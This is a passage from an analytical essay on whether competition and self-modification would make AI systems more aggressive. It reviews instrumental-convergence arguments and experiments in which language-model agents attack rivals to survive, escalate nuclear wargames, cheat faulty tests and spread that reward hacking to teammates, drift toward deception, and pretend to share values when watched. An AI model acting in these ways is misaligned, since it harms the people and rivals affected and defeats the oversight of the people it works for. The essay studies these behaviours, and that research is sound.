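In his next objection, Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has a hundred states and staying awake offers ten, the calculation that favoured staying on now implies that about 91 percent of random agents would choose Dreamland. If this result is right, there is an easy way to make AIs harmless. One could reject it because an intelligent agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, but then one could no longer argue from the number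 of states that agents will resist being switched off.

The third objection is that an AI acts on the goals it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Thorstad would help an old lady across the street, not rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most shufflings of his values would make him a criminal, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one. His upbringing made some values far more likely than others, and training does the same for an AI.

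How reassuring this is depends on how the AIs are trained. Thorstad thinks systems trained on a vast range of human writing are unlikely to pick up catastrophically wrong goals. As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and its answer rejected the idea for sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer is weak evidence of what it would do under pressure from a rival. Training could also favour ruthless goals over gentle ones, in which case the theorems would understate the danger.

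### If an AI's goals were random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) grants, for the sake of argument, the assumption Thorstad attacks, that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, with no outcome favoured in advance. Gallow then asks which choices such an AI would be more likely to make if it were perfectly rational.

In a one-off choice between two actions, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other, whatever the actions lead to. If an AI with random desires can care about the choice itself as well as its results, it has at least a 25 percent chance of choosing any given option out of three, and at least a 12.5 percent chance out of four. These results have little bearing on weapons or computing power, because those are valuable for what an agent can do with them later, and a one-off choice leaves out any later actions.

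Gallow finds that, in longer sequences of choices, an AI tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance, actions that allow more choices later, and actions that keep its desires as they are. None of these biases is a general bias towards resources, survival or self-improvement. For example, an AI biased towards having more choices might prefer a game of Russian roulette that offers another choice each time it survives to a safe option that leaves it no further choices.

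The preference for leaving less to chance counts slightly against self-modification. An AI that makes itself more intelligent can't be sure what its improved self will choose. An AI that makes itself more aggressive faces similar uncertainty, since it would also have to guess how B would react.

Gallow derives a bias towards keeping one's desires by counting possible results. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change them so that it is sure to choose a. The agent may care which desires it has as well as what it gets, so there are three possible results: it keeps its desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. If its desires are random, each result is equally likely to be its favourite, so it has a two-in-three chance of keeping them.

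A rival changes the count. Suppose A could make its rival B retreat by changing itself, and that this would open up five new results.

- If A has replaced its final goals, its later self will choose among the five by standards that A does not share. From A's present point of view, it gets one more or less arbitrary result against the two it could choose between by staying the same. It still changes itself only one time in three.
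- If A has only become readier to retaliate and otherwise chooses as before, it can pick its favourite of the five. It now changes itself five times out of seven.

On Gallow's assumptions, most random agents have a reason to change their dispositions, but not to replace their goals, if a rival backs down. This reason depends on the rival's retreat, though, and an AI could also create new possible outcomes by making itself visibly trustworthy.

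Gallow also considers an AI that can bind its future self to a plan. It would choose among whole plans by expected utility, and random desires would be as likely to favour one plan as another. So the ability to make commitments does not by itself create a bias towards threats.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea of convergence. He measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can choose from, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it than the other. If it extends the range in every direction, as having all-purpose resources such as money or computing power might, any agent that cares about outcomes at all will choose it and accept some risk to reach it.

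In most real choices, though, each option makes some outcomes easier to reach and others harder. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any single outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 percent, leaving the other nine at about 8 percent each.

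- An A that would be happy with nine of the outcomes and dreads the tenth does better in the first position. It avoids the bad outcome for certain there, but in the second position it would still face it with a probability of about 8 percent.
- An A that wants only one of the outcomes does better in the second position, where it has a 25 percent chance of getting it instead of about 11 percent.

Two AIs that both want power may therefore want different kinds of it. An AI that is easy to please mainly wants protection from disaster, which suggests armour and backups. One that is hard to please may want a chance at everything, even at great risk. Rivalry alone does not determine which kind A will resemble.

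Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power, because being able to bring about any outcome helps with almost every goal. It predicts much less in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, such as a quiet life. The approach is therefore least useful for predicting what agents with real rivals would do. It also leaves out self-modification entirely, because Tarsney assumes that agents are certain their goals will never change.

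One agent's gain in power also doesn't have to be another's loss. If friends ordering a pizza are all so polite that each would accept anyone's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Power comes at others' expense when agents want different things and won't give way, as with A and B over the data centre. Tarsney leaves open the question of when an agent that seeks power would also want to weaken others.

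### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

All these agents at least have a reason to protect the goals they have. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires even that. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent can abandon a goal without breaking its rules:

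1. While A still has the goal, it has not yet failed to achieve it by abandoning it.
2. After A has abandoned the goal, not achieving it is no longer a failure to achieve one of A's goals.
3. So there is no time at which A neglects a required means to a goal that it has.

A critic answered with a simplified version of one of their own examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that if she doesn't press a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. The critic argued that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and can see that her decision will prevent one.

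Southan and his co-authors accept that it is normally irrational to give up something one will need later. They make an exception for goals themselves, because once Marian has given up her goal of painting the wall, she won't mind that it stays unpainted.

The critic has the stronger argument about A and B. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent uses its present goals to evaluate the whole future, including the part in which it would no longer have them, so it would press the button. Much of the disagreement is about what it means to have a goal. In replies to readers, Southan defined a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and suggested that an AI might hold one less deeply than a person holds a moral conviction. He also said that preserving a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that the argument is not a prediction about what AIs will do.

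The argument is directly about self-modification, but it doesn't involve rivals. If it is right, it removes an obstacle to an AI changing its goals but gives the AI no motive to make them more aggressive. An AI that could readily drop its goals would also have little reason to defend them by giving itself a lasting desire for revenge. The same attitude that would lead A to arm itself for the sake of its future paperclips would also lead it to protect its desire for paperclips.

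### Aggression that no AI chooses

The doubts discussed so far, about whether AIs are lasting, far-sighted agents, weaken the argument. The main reply is that competition could produce aggressive AIs even if no AI chose to become aggressive. Antelopes similarly evolved to run faster because slow ones left fewer young, without any antelope deciding to become faster.

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer copies of themselves because of them. None of this requires foresight or goals. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that AIs will meet all three conditions. Companies build many different systems. They base new systems on old ones by reusing code, training an earlier model further or imitating a competitor's. They also keep and copy the systems that do well. Hendrycks expects competition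 between companies and between armies to favour AIs that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. Such an AI would be selfish only in the sense that biologists call a gene selfish, meaning that its traits would help it spread at others' expense.

A small advantage is enough if selection continues for long enough. Suppose one AI system in a hundred is aggressive, and that in each generation developers make 1.2 copies of an aggressive system for every copy of a docile one. The odds that a randomly chosen system is aggressive then grow by the same factor each time:

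new odds = old odds × 1.2

The aggressive systems start outnumbered 99 to 1, but after 26 generations they are the majority. Antelopes take many decades to go through 26 generations, but a program might go through 26 versions in a few years. As with the hawks, though, the advantage could shrink as aggressive systems became common and met each other more often.

Training is a kind of selection because it keeps the changes that improve a system's score. Turner sketches a future in which researchers train AIs alongside one another on a wide range of tasks. The AIs come to value staying alive, gaining resources and forming coalitions because those things raised their scores during training. In another sketch, thousands of narrow systems compete for people's attention and money until nobody can remove them. None of those systems needs a plan or a lasting goal. Turner describes both stories as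 too specific to come true in detail. Even in the first, the AIs come to value coalitions as well as resources, so the pressure is not purely towards aggression.

Competition can also force choices on people who would rather not make them. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* gives the example of companies that use pesticides to make their products. A company might prefer a less dangerous pesticide, but if it costs more, customers will go to a competitor that uses the cheaper one, and nobody will be better off. With AI, all the companies could search for pesticides that work better and whose harms are harder to trace. Each would have to use what the search found or lose its market. This account relies on companies' choices rather than inheritance, but the two can work together. If companies that refuse to use a ruthless system go out of business, that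 system spreads.

AI Impacts counters that it knows of no case in which dynamics of this kind have been bad enough to threaten humanity's existence. It also argues that AI could make them milder. For example, an arms race continues partly because each side thinks it might win, so better information about who is ahead could persuade the side that is behind to stop.

### Who makes the change

Selection still supports the prediction that competition would make AIs more aggressive, but not the claim that they would redesign themselves. An army that orders a more ruthless targeting system changes an AI for the army's reasons, and the AI may have no goals at all.

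| Source of the change | What determines its direction | Does the AI need lasting goals? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI edits itself or builds a successor | What it expects to serve its present goals | Yes |
| A developer or army redesigns it | What the developer or army wants | No |
| Training or the market favours some versions over others | Which versions score or sell best | No |

These routes call for different precautions. Keeping A away from its own code would prevent it from editing itself, but would not stop a company from copying whichever version of A won the most contracts. The routes can also combine. For example, developers might ask an AI to help design possible successors, then keep the one that earns the most.

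Selection does not have to favour aggression either, since breeders used it to turn wolves into lapdogs. People decide which AIs to copy, and most buyers do not want a system that ignores instructions, threatens customers or exposes them to lawsuits. Laws can make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, and developers can test each new version and train unwanted behaviour out of it.

Whether this correction would eliminate aggression depends on how large an advantage aggression gives, compared with how reliably people catch it between one version and the next. Suppose, as before, that aggressive systems leave 1.2 times as many copies as docile ones. If developers remove the aggression from 10 percent of the aggressive systems' copies in each generation, aggressive systems settle at 40 percent of the total. If they remove it from one in six or more, aggressive systems die out. If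 aggression doubled the number of copies, developers would have to remove it from at least half of them to get the same result.

An AI that is docile towards its owner may still be aggressive towards others. A company that uses A to negotiate with B's owner wants A to obey the company, but may be happy for A to bluff, threaten and exploit B. Breeders made guard dogs as well as lapdogs, and an army would want a system that obeyed its own officers and was dangerous to everybody else. Buyers can be trusted to select against aggression that hurts them, but aggression that hurts their competitors might help sell the AI. Only laws, insurers or agreements between buyers give anyone a reason to select against that kind of aggression.

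Buyers can select only for what they can see. In the pesticide example, competition rewards harm that nobody can trace, and a market for safe AI could likewise reward systems that behave well when tested and differently elsewhere. A reader who debated goals with Southan similarly argued that pretending to share people's values may be easier for a system to learn than adopting them, in which case training might favour the pretence. Such a system would need some ability to tell when people were watching, so it would be closer to the original argument's scheming agent than an antelope is.

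The number of independent developers would also matter. With thousands of them, a few will probably copy an aggressive system that sells well, whatever the rest decide. If a handful of companies produce nearly all the capable systems, each can choose to reject a trait, and they or their governments can agree to reject it together. Publishing models openly would weaken that control, because anyone could then alter and copy them.

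Researchers can measure some of these quantities. They can check whether a trait persists after retraining, and whether a system behaves differently when it has evidence that it isn't being tested. They can also have AI systems compete and see whether the aggressive ones do better.

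## What AI systems have done in competition so far

Researchers have often tested how AI agents behave when resources are scarce, but they have done little to test how agents would redesign themselves. Whether rivals and scarcity make agents act more aggressively is a separate question from whether agents that can change themselves would become more aggressive, because an agent that attacks a rival when resources run short may have been willing to do so all along.

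### Apples and beams

The best-known early experiment on scarcity is now mainly of historical interest, because it used small neural networks that learned from scratch by trial and error. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) had two agents collect apples on a grid in a game called Gathering. Each apple was worth one point and grew back after a delay that the researchers varied. An agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earned no points, so an agent's only reason to fire was to have the apples to itself.

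After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples grew back slowly and much less where apples were plentiful. They also fired more when a hit removed the rival for longer. The paper shows these rates only in charts. Agents that cared more about future points also fired more, since the extra apples come only after the rival has gone. This fits the earlier point that an AI has little use for aggression unless its goals extend beyond the present moment.

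Agents with larger networks also fired more in the apple-picking game. In a second game that Leibo and colleagues ran, two wolves earned more by catching their prey together, and agents with larger networks cooperated more. In both games the extra capacity helped with the behavior that was harder to learn, since hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples and hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone. The results therefore don't show that more capable AIs are more aggressive in general.

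The main weakness here is that the agents could not talk, trade or divide the orchard, so they could not have bargained even if bargaining would have benefited them. They also could not choose how they changed. The training rule changed them to score more points, and firing won points when apples were scarce.

Researchers have since rebuilt the game for language models. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), language models write the programs that control the agents, apples return after 25 steps, and two hits remove a rival for 25 steps. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) puts five agents in an orchard where an eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby, so agents that eat too many can permanently end the supply. Its instructions tell each agent that only its own points count and that zapping a rival earns no points for anyone, though the victim loses 12 steps and has to walk back. Both versions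 keep the best feature of the 2017 design, which is that attacking a rival benefits an agent only through what it can gather while the rival is away.

### Language models without food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models on a grid where agents lose energy at every step and die when it runs out. The instructions listed the possible actions, including giving energy to a neighbour and killing a neighbour to take its energy, but did not tell the agents to survive. In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps, and killing the other could at most double that.

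The researchers ran this test on eight models from 2024 and 2025, then repeated it with a sentence added to the instructions telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack | With the "game" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Three other GPT models and two Claude models | 0% | 0% |

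One agent announced, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, shared its energy in 83.3 percent of trials.

Every percentage in the results is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that each condition had only six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. A gap that large would occur about 8 percent of the time even if the sentence had no effect. The paper concludes that larger models are more aggressive, but the table does not support this, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

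The comparison between scarcity and plenty was also poorly controlled. Masumori and Ikegami ran a separate simulation with food, up to 60 agents and 1,000 steps, in which agents could also reproduce. GPT-4o shared a lot in that simulation and attacked occasionally. Hunger plausibly increased its aggression, but so much else differed between the two set-ups that we can't tell how much of the increase came from hunger. A better test would have changed only the amount of food.

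### Nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 two-player games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

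At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Their mildest action, returning to the starting line, made up 6.9 percent of their choices. After one side took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

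The games with and without a deadline offer the nearest thing to a comparison condition, and GPT-5.2 changed most between them. On the game's escalation scale, where 450 means tactical nuclear use and 1,000 means all-out nuclear war, its median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight games with a deadline. An AI that seems restrained may therefore become very aggressive when it is about to lose for good, much as Turchin and Denkenberger would expect. But the deadlines came with different stories about what was at stake, which may have caused part of the change.

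The rules also favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, one cautious and the other dramatic and risk-tolerant, and named one side the aggressor. In one game, Claude explained a nuclear threat by citing its role as aggressor and an instruction that "this opportunity may not come again". Two of the three cases of all-out nuclear war came from a feature that sometimes accidentally made a player's move more escalatory than the one it had chosen.

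However, when GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in the full 40 turns, although one was slowly losing ground. In the same dispute, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats, and their game ended in 16 turns. Payne points out that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. They do show that different pairs of models can escalate to different degrees under the same incentives.

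### What prompts, roles and training data explain

Much of the aggression in these experiments depends on how the instructions are worded. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) compares ordinary debates between language models with debates whose instructions stress competition. Under the competitive instructions, the models boasted, used inflammatory language and became more aggressive, while in the ordinary debates they did little more than boast slightly. This is a cleaner comparison than Payne's, but it covers only hostile language, and it tests the effect of telling a model to compete rather than of having a rival.

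Some researchers deliberately prompt agents to be aggressive. In one set of instructions in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents read that rewards are finite and that the best strategies are often "unapologetically aggressive". The instructions also encourage agents to get rivals removed by inventing reasons to report them. This is a sensible way to test whether a system of rules can withstand hostile agents. But an agent that files false reports under these instructions is doing what it was told, so its behaviour is poor evidence of how competition affects an AI.

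Role-play could explain much of the rest. A language model is trained on many stories about starving survivors and cornered leaders, and it may treat its situation as another such story and continue it. GPT-4o's drop in aggression when one sentence called the situation a game fits this explanation. Masumori and Ikegami conclude instead that its aggression came from a real survival instinct, which the word "game" switched off. Their data fit both readings. They also tested whether the violent wording of the instructions was the cause, and found similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with "attack".

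But prompts cannot explain why models given the same prompt behave differently. In the famine test, GPT-4o attacked and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared. Payne had each model play both leaders and found that it kept the same style in both roles. These differences must come from how companies built and trained the models. Payne suspects that training from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate as helpful and harmless, made GPT-5.2 restrained. The models' readiness to use tactical nuclear weapons might come from Cold War writings that treat such weapons as usable. These are reasonable guesses, but nobody in these studies trained the same model on different texts to see what changed.

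An AI playing a ruthless general while connected to real weapons would do real damage, so whether it is playing a part matters little to a victim. It matters more for the argument about self-modification, because a character that one sentence can switch off is not a goal that the AI would protect or build into its successor.

### When success decides what survives

In other experiments, competition changed the agents themselves, but the agents did not choose the changes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences. A model wrote two competing sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini picked a favourite. The researchers trained the model on the winners. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each message. GPT-4o then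 checked new messages for several kinds of harm.

Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The best-known figure is a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66 percent of posts to 4.79 percent. Llama's disinformation rate on the same task fell from 7.78 percent to 5.53 percent. Qwen's share of populist campaign statements, which often attack an enemy and so come closest to aggression, rose from about 27 percent to 30 percent.

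It is less clear that competition was the cause. El and Zou compare the trained models with the same models before training. To isolate the effect of competition, they would need a third group trained just as much on messages people liked, but without any contest between messages. One of the sales results also fits poorly with the idea that winning required harm. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by 57 percent, but its chance of beating the untrained model rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

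Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included a control in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They created populations of 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, that answered arithmetic questions for money. The agents differed only in their instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a randomly reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no information about how the market worked, no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds.

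Every answer earned 100 units. One market fined agents 500 for a mistake, and the other charged them 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. An agent starting with 1,000 units and writing the initial average of 309 tokens would go bankrupt in its fifth round in the second market. After 25 rounds, the results across ten runs of each market were:

| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, last round |
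|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost money | 37% | 94% | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 160 |
| Random replacement, no market | 38% | 67% | 383 |

The third row is the control. Rewording alone may have made the agents somewhat more careful, although that change could have been chance. Selection then pushed the two markets in opposite directions. The agents had no way to attack or meet one another, so the experiment can't show whether markets make agents more aggressive, but it supports the view that competition has no built-in direction. Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though nobody was paying for wrong answers, because the agents that wrote least also reasoned least. Aggression could likewise spread because it accompanied something buyers wanted, such as speed, or disappear because it accompanied something they disliked.

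### Conduct that spreads between teammates

AI agents can also pick up behaviour from one another while they work, without new training or rewritten instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running the model GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They could report the fault or, against their instructions, cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

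When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94 percent of agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents who then saw one still cheated. Vaid also placed one permanent cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

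These agents were teammates rather than rivals, and their cheating was not aggression, because they took nothing from one another and threatened nobody. The experiments are relevant to competition only because they show that an agent's conduct can depend heavily on what it sees others get away with. If attacks spread in the same way, many AIs might imitate one that profited from raiding its neighbours, and none of them would need to edit its own code. But Vaid leaves open whether other kinds of misconduct spread like this.

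The spread of cheating also had strong limits. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Where the record did not mark the cheat as accepted, one warning from an honest teammate cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. The habit also mostly failed to carry over to new agents. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent without that exposure. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent, close to the rate without any exposure. If the first agent's goals had really changed, it should have passed them on more reliably.

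### Agents that rewrite their own code

The best-known system that edits itself takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that would rewrite its code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system keeps an archive of programming agents and repeats four steps:

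1. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. The agent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into its own code.
4. The new version takes a programming test and joins the archive if it works and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a set of problems based on real software faults, up from 20 percent. On a second set in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 percent to 30.7 percent. Two comparison systems did worse. In one, the original agent made every edit, so improvements in the agents did not lead to better editing. The other kept only the latest version, so a bad edit was hard to undo.

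The agents made ordinary engineering changes to themselves. They added better tools for viewing and editing files, and began making several attempts at a problem and picking the best. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour. This is weak evidence that self-modifying AIs are peaceful, because the agents ran in isolation with nobody to attack and competed only for the chance to have descendants. They also could not alter the language model they ran on, the method for choosing parents or the test that measured success.

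Later systems have loosened some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive whole families of agents are, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents and the older Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This brings them much closer to the freedom that theorists assume, but such an AI may still be working towards a target that people set.

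### Rewriting with a rival in the room

A few experiments combine competition with some form of rewriting. In *Agents of Change* (2025), language-model agents revise their own instructions and code to get better at the board game Settlers of Catan, and they consistently beat versions that cannot change. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs share one computer memory and try to make each other crash. They trained each new program against all the earlier ones, and separate runs converged on programs that behaved alike. These programs were highly aggressive, but the game requires them to destroy their opponents, and the language model that wrote them did not change.

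*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing the question. Two agents bid for a contract by describing their abilities to a client, who cannot check what they say. After a session, an agent reviews what it and its rival did and rewrites its own instructions. The study used 50 invented contracts and six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The researchers steered some agents towards honesty and others towards deception, and let the rest reflect freely. The paper reports that agents left to reflect freely drifted towards deception. Among agents permitted to deceive, the model Qwen3-Max raised its win rate from 12 to 56 percent after rewriting its instructions, while telling more falsehoods.

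Here, agents with a rival did rewrite themselves for the worse, but there are several reasons to be cautious about the result. Even before any rewriting, and without permission to deceive, the agents said something false in at least 84 percent of single-round sessions, so their honesty had little room to decline. Each agent revised its instructions only once. An older model, GPT-4o, played both the client and the auditor who counted the lies, although the researchers checked its judgments against those of people. And lying to a customer is harmful, but it does not use force or threats against the rival.

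In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), by contrast, an AI researcher banned agents from using a weapon. The researcher rewrites the instructions for a model that programs a whole group of agents. Apples are scarce, and the agents must clean a river so that they will grow. The agents can also fire a beam that hurts others. In one version, the researcher's target was the score of the worst-off agent. It expanded the instructions from 165 lines to 325, added a rota for sharing the cleaning, and wrote "NEVER use BEAM", because banning the beam served that target.

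| Work | Who sets the goal | What can change | Are rivals present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Researchers, through a programming test | The agent's code, but not its model | No |
| *Agents of Change* | The rules of the board game | The agent's instructions and code | Yes |
| Kumar and colleagues | The rules of Core War | The competing programs | Yes |
| Ying and colleagues | Researchers, who tell agents to win the contract | The agent's instructions | Yes |
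| *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* | Researchers, through a score for the group | Other agents' instructions | The agents share resources, but one program author plans for all of them |

In every row, someone other than the AI agent defines success. No published experiment seems to have let AI agents choose their own objectives while facing rivals. These studies can therefore show which tactics an agent adopts to win, but not whether competition would change its goals.

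### The missing experiment

Such an experiment is feasible with current tools. Two agents would share a pool of computers, and each would start with a task unrelated to fighting, such as finding as many proofs as possible. In every round, an agent could claim machines, offer to split them, or disable the other's machines for a few rounds. Before the first round, each agent could edit a file listing its objectives and their weights. It could leave the file unchanged, or give weight to keeping promises, punishing attacks, or its rival's success or losses. A fresh copy of the model would then play using only the edited file, so one agent would choose the goals and another would act on them, as in the models of owners and managers.

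The researchers would first have to check that the agents cared about their goals at all. With no rival and plenty of computers, an agent whose goal is to prove theorems should accept a faster search program but refuse a change to that goal. If it freely rewrites its goals even then, the researchers can't learn much about the effects of rivalry from its later edits.

The researchers would mainly compare scarcity with a rival to equal scarcity without one, where random breakdowns took away as many machines as B would have. They would also vary whether B could read A's file, and whether B tended to back off or retaliate when A looked tough. They could start by using simple programs as B, so that they knew how it would respond. If A edits its goals for the reasons that game theorists give, then when B can see the change, A should make itself tougher if B backs off and gentler if B responds in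 kind. It should leave its goals alone when B cannot see them.

These predictions would also help the researchers tell whether an agent was calculating or imitating. An agent copying stories about ruthless competitors would probably make itself tougher whatever B did. The researchers could test this further by describing the same contest as a war, as a business dispute and as a set of numbered options with no story. They should leave out personalities, praise for boldness and any suggestion that one side is the aggressor. A control group with random edits, like the one in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, would show whether the available choices biased the results.

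To find out what the edits had changed, the researchers would place each edited copy with a harmless stranger that had nothing it needed. A copy that still attacked would have come to value fighting for its own sake. One that attacked only when it gained machines might be using force as a tactic, which it could have done with its original goals. The researchers would also count the proofs each copy found, because the original agent should have judged the edits by that number.

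If 20 percent of agents made themselves more aggressive without a rival and 40 percent did so with one, about 80 independent runs of each condition would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. That is many more runs than the famine experiment seems to have used, and about as many as Vaid ran in most conditions.

The greatest difficulty is that a model may treat an objective in a text file as just another instruction, and drop it when the next one arrives. In a more demanding version, the researchers would train each copy on the objectives its predecessor had chosen, then let it change them back. If a copy had come to value its rival's losses, it should choose to keep that objective.
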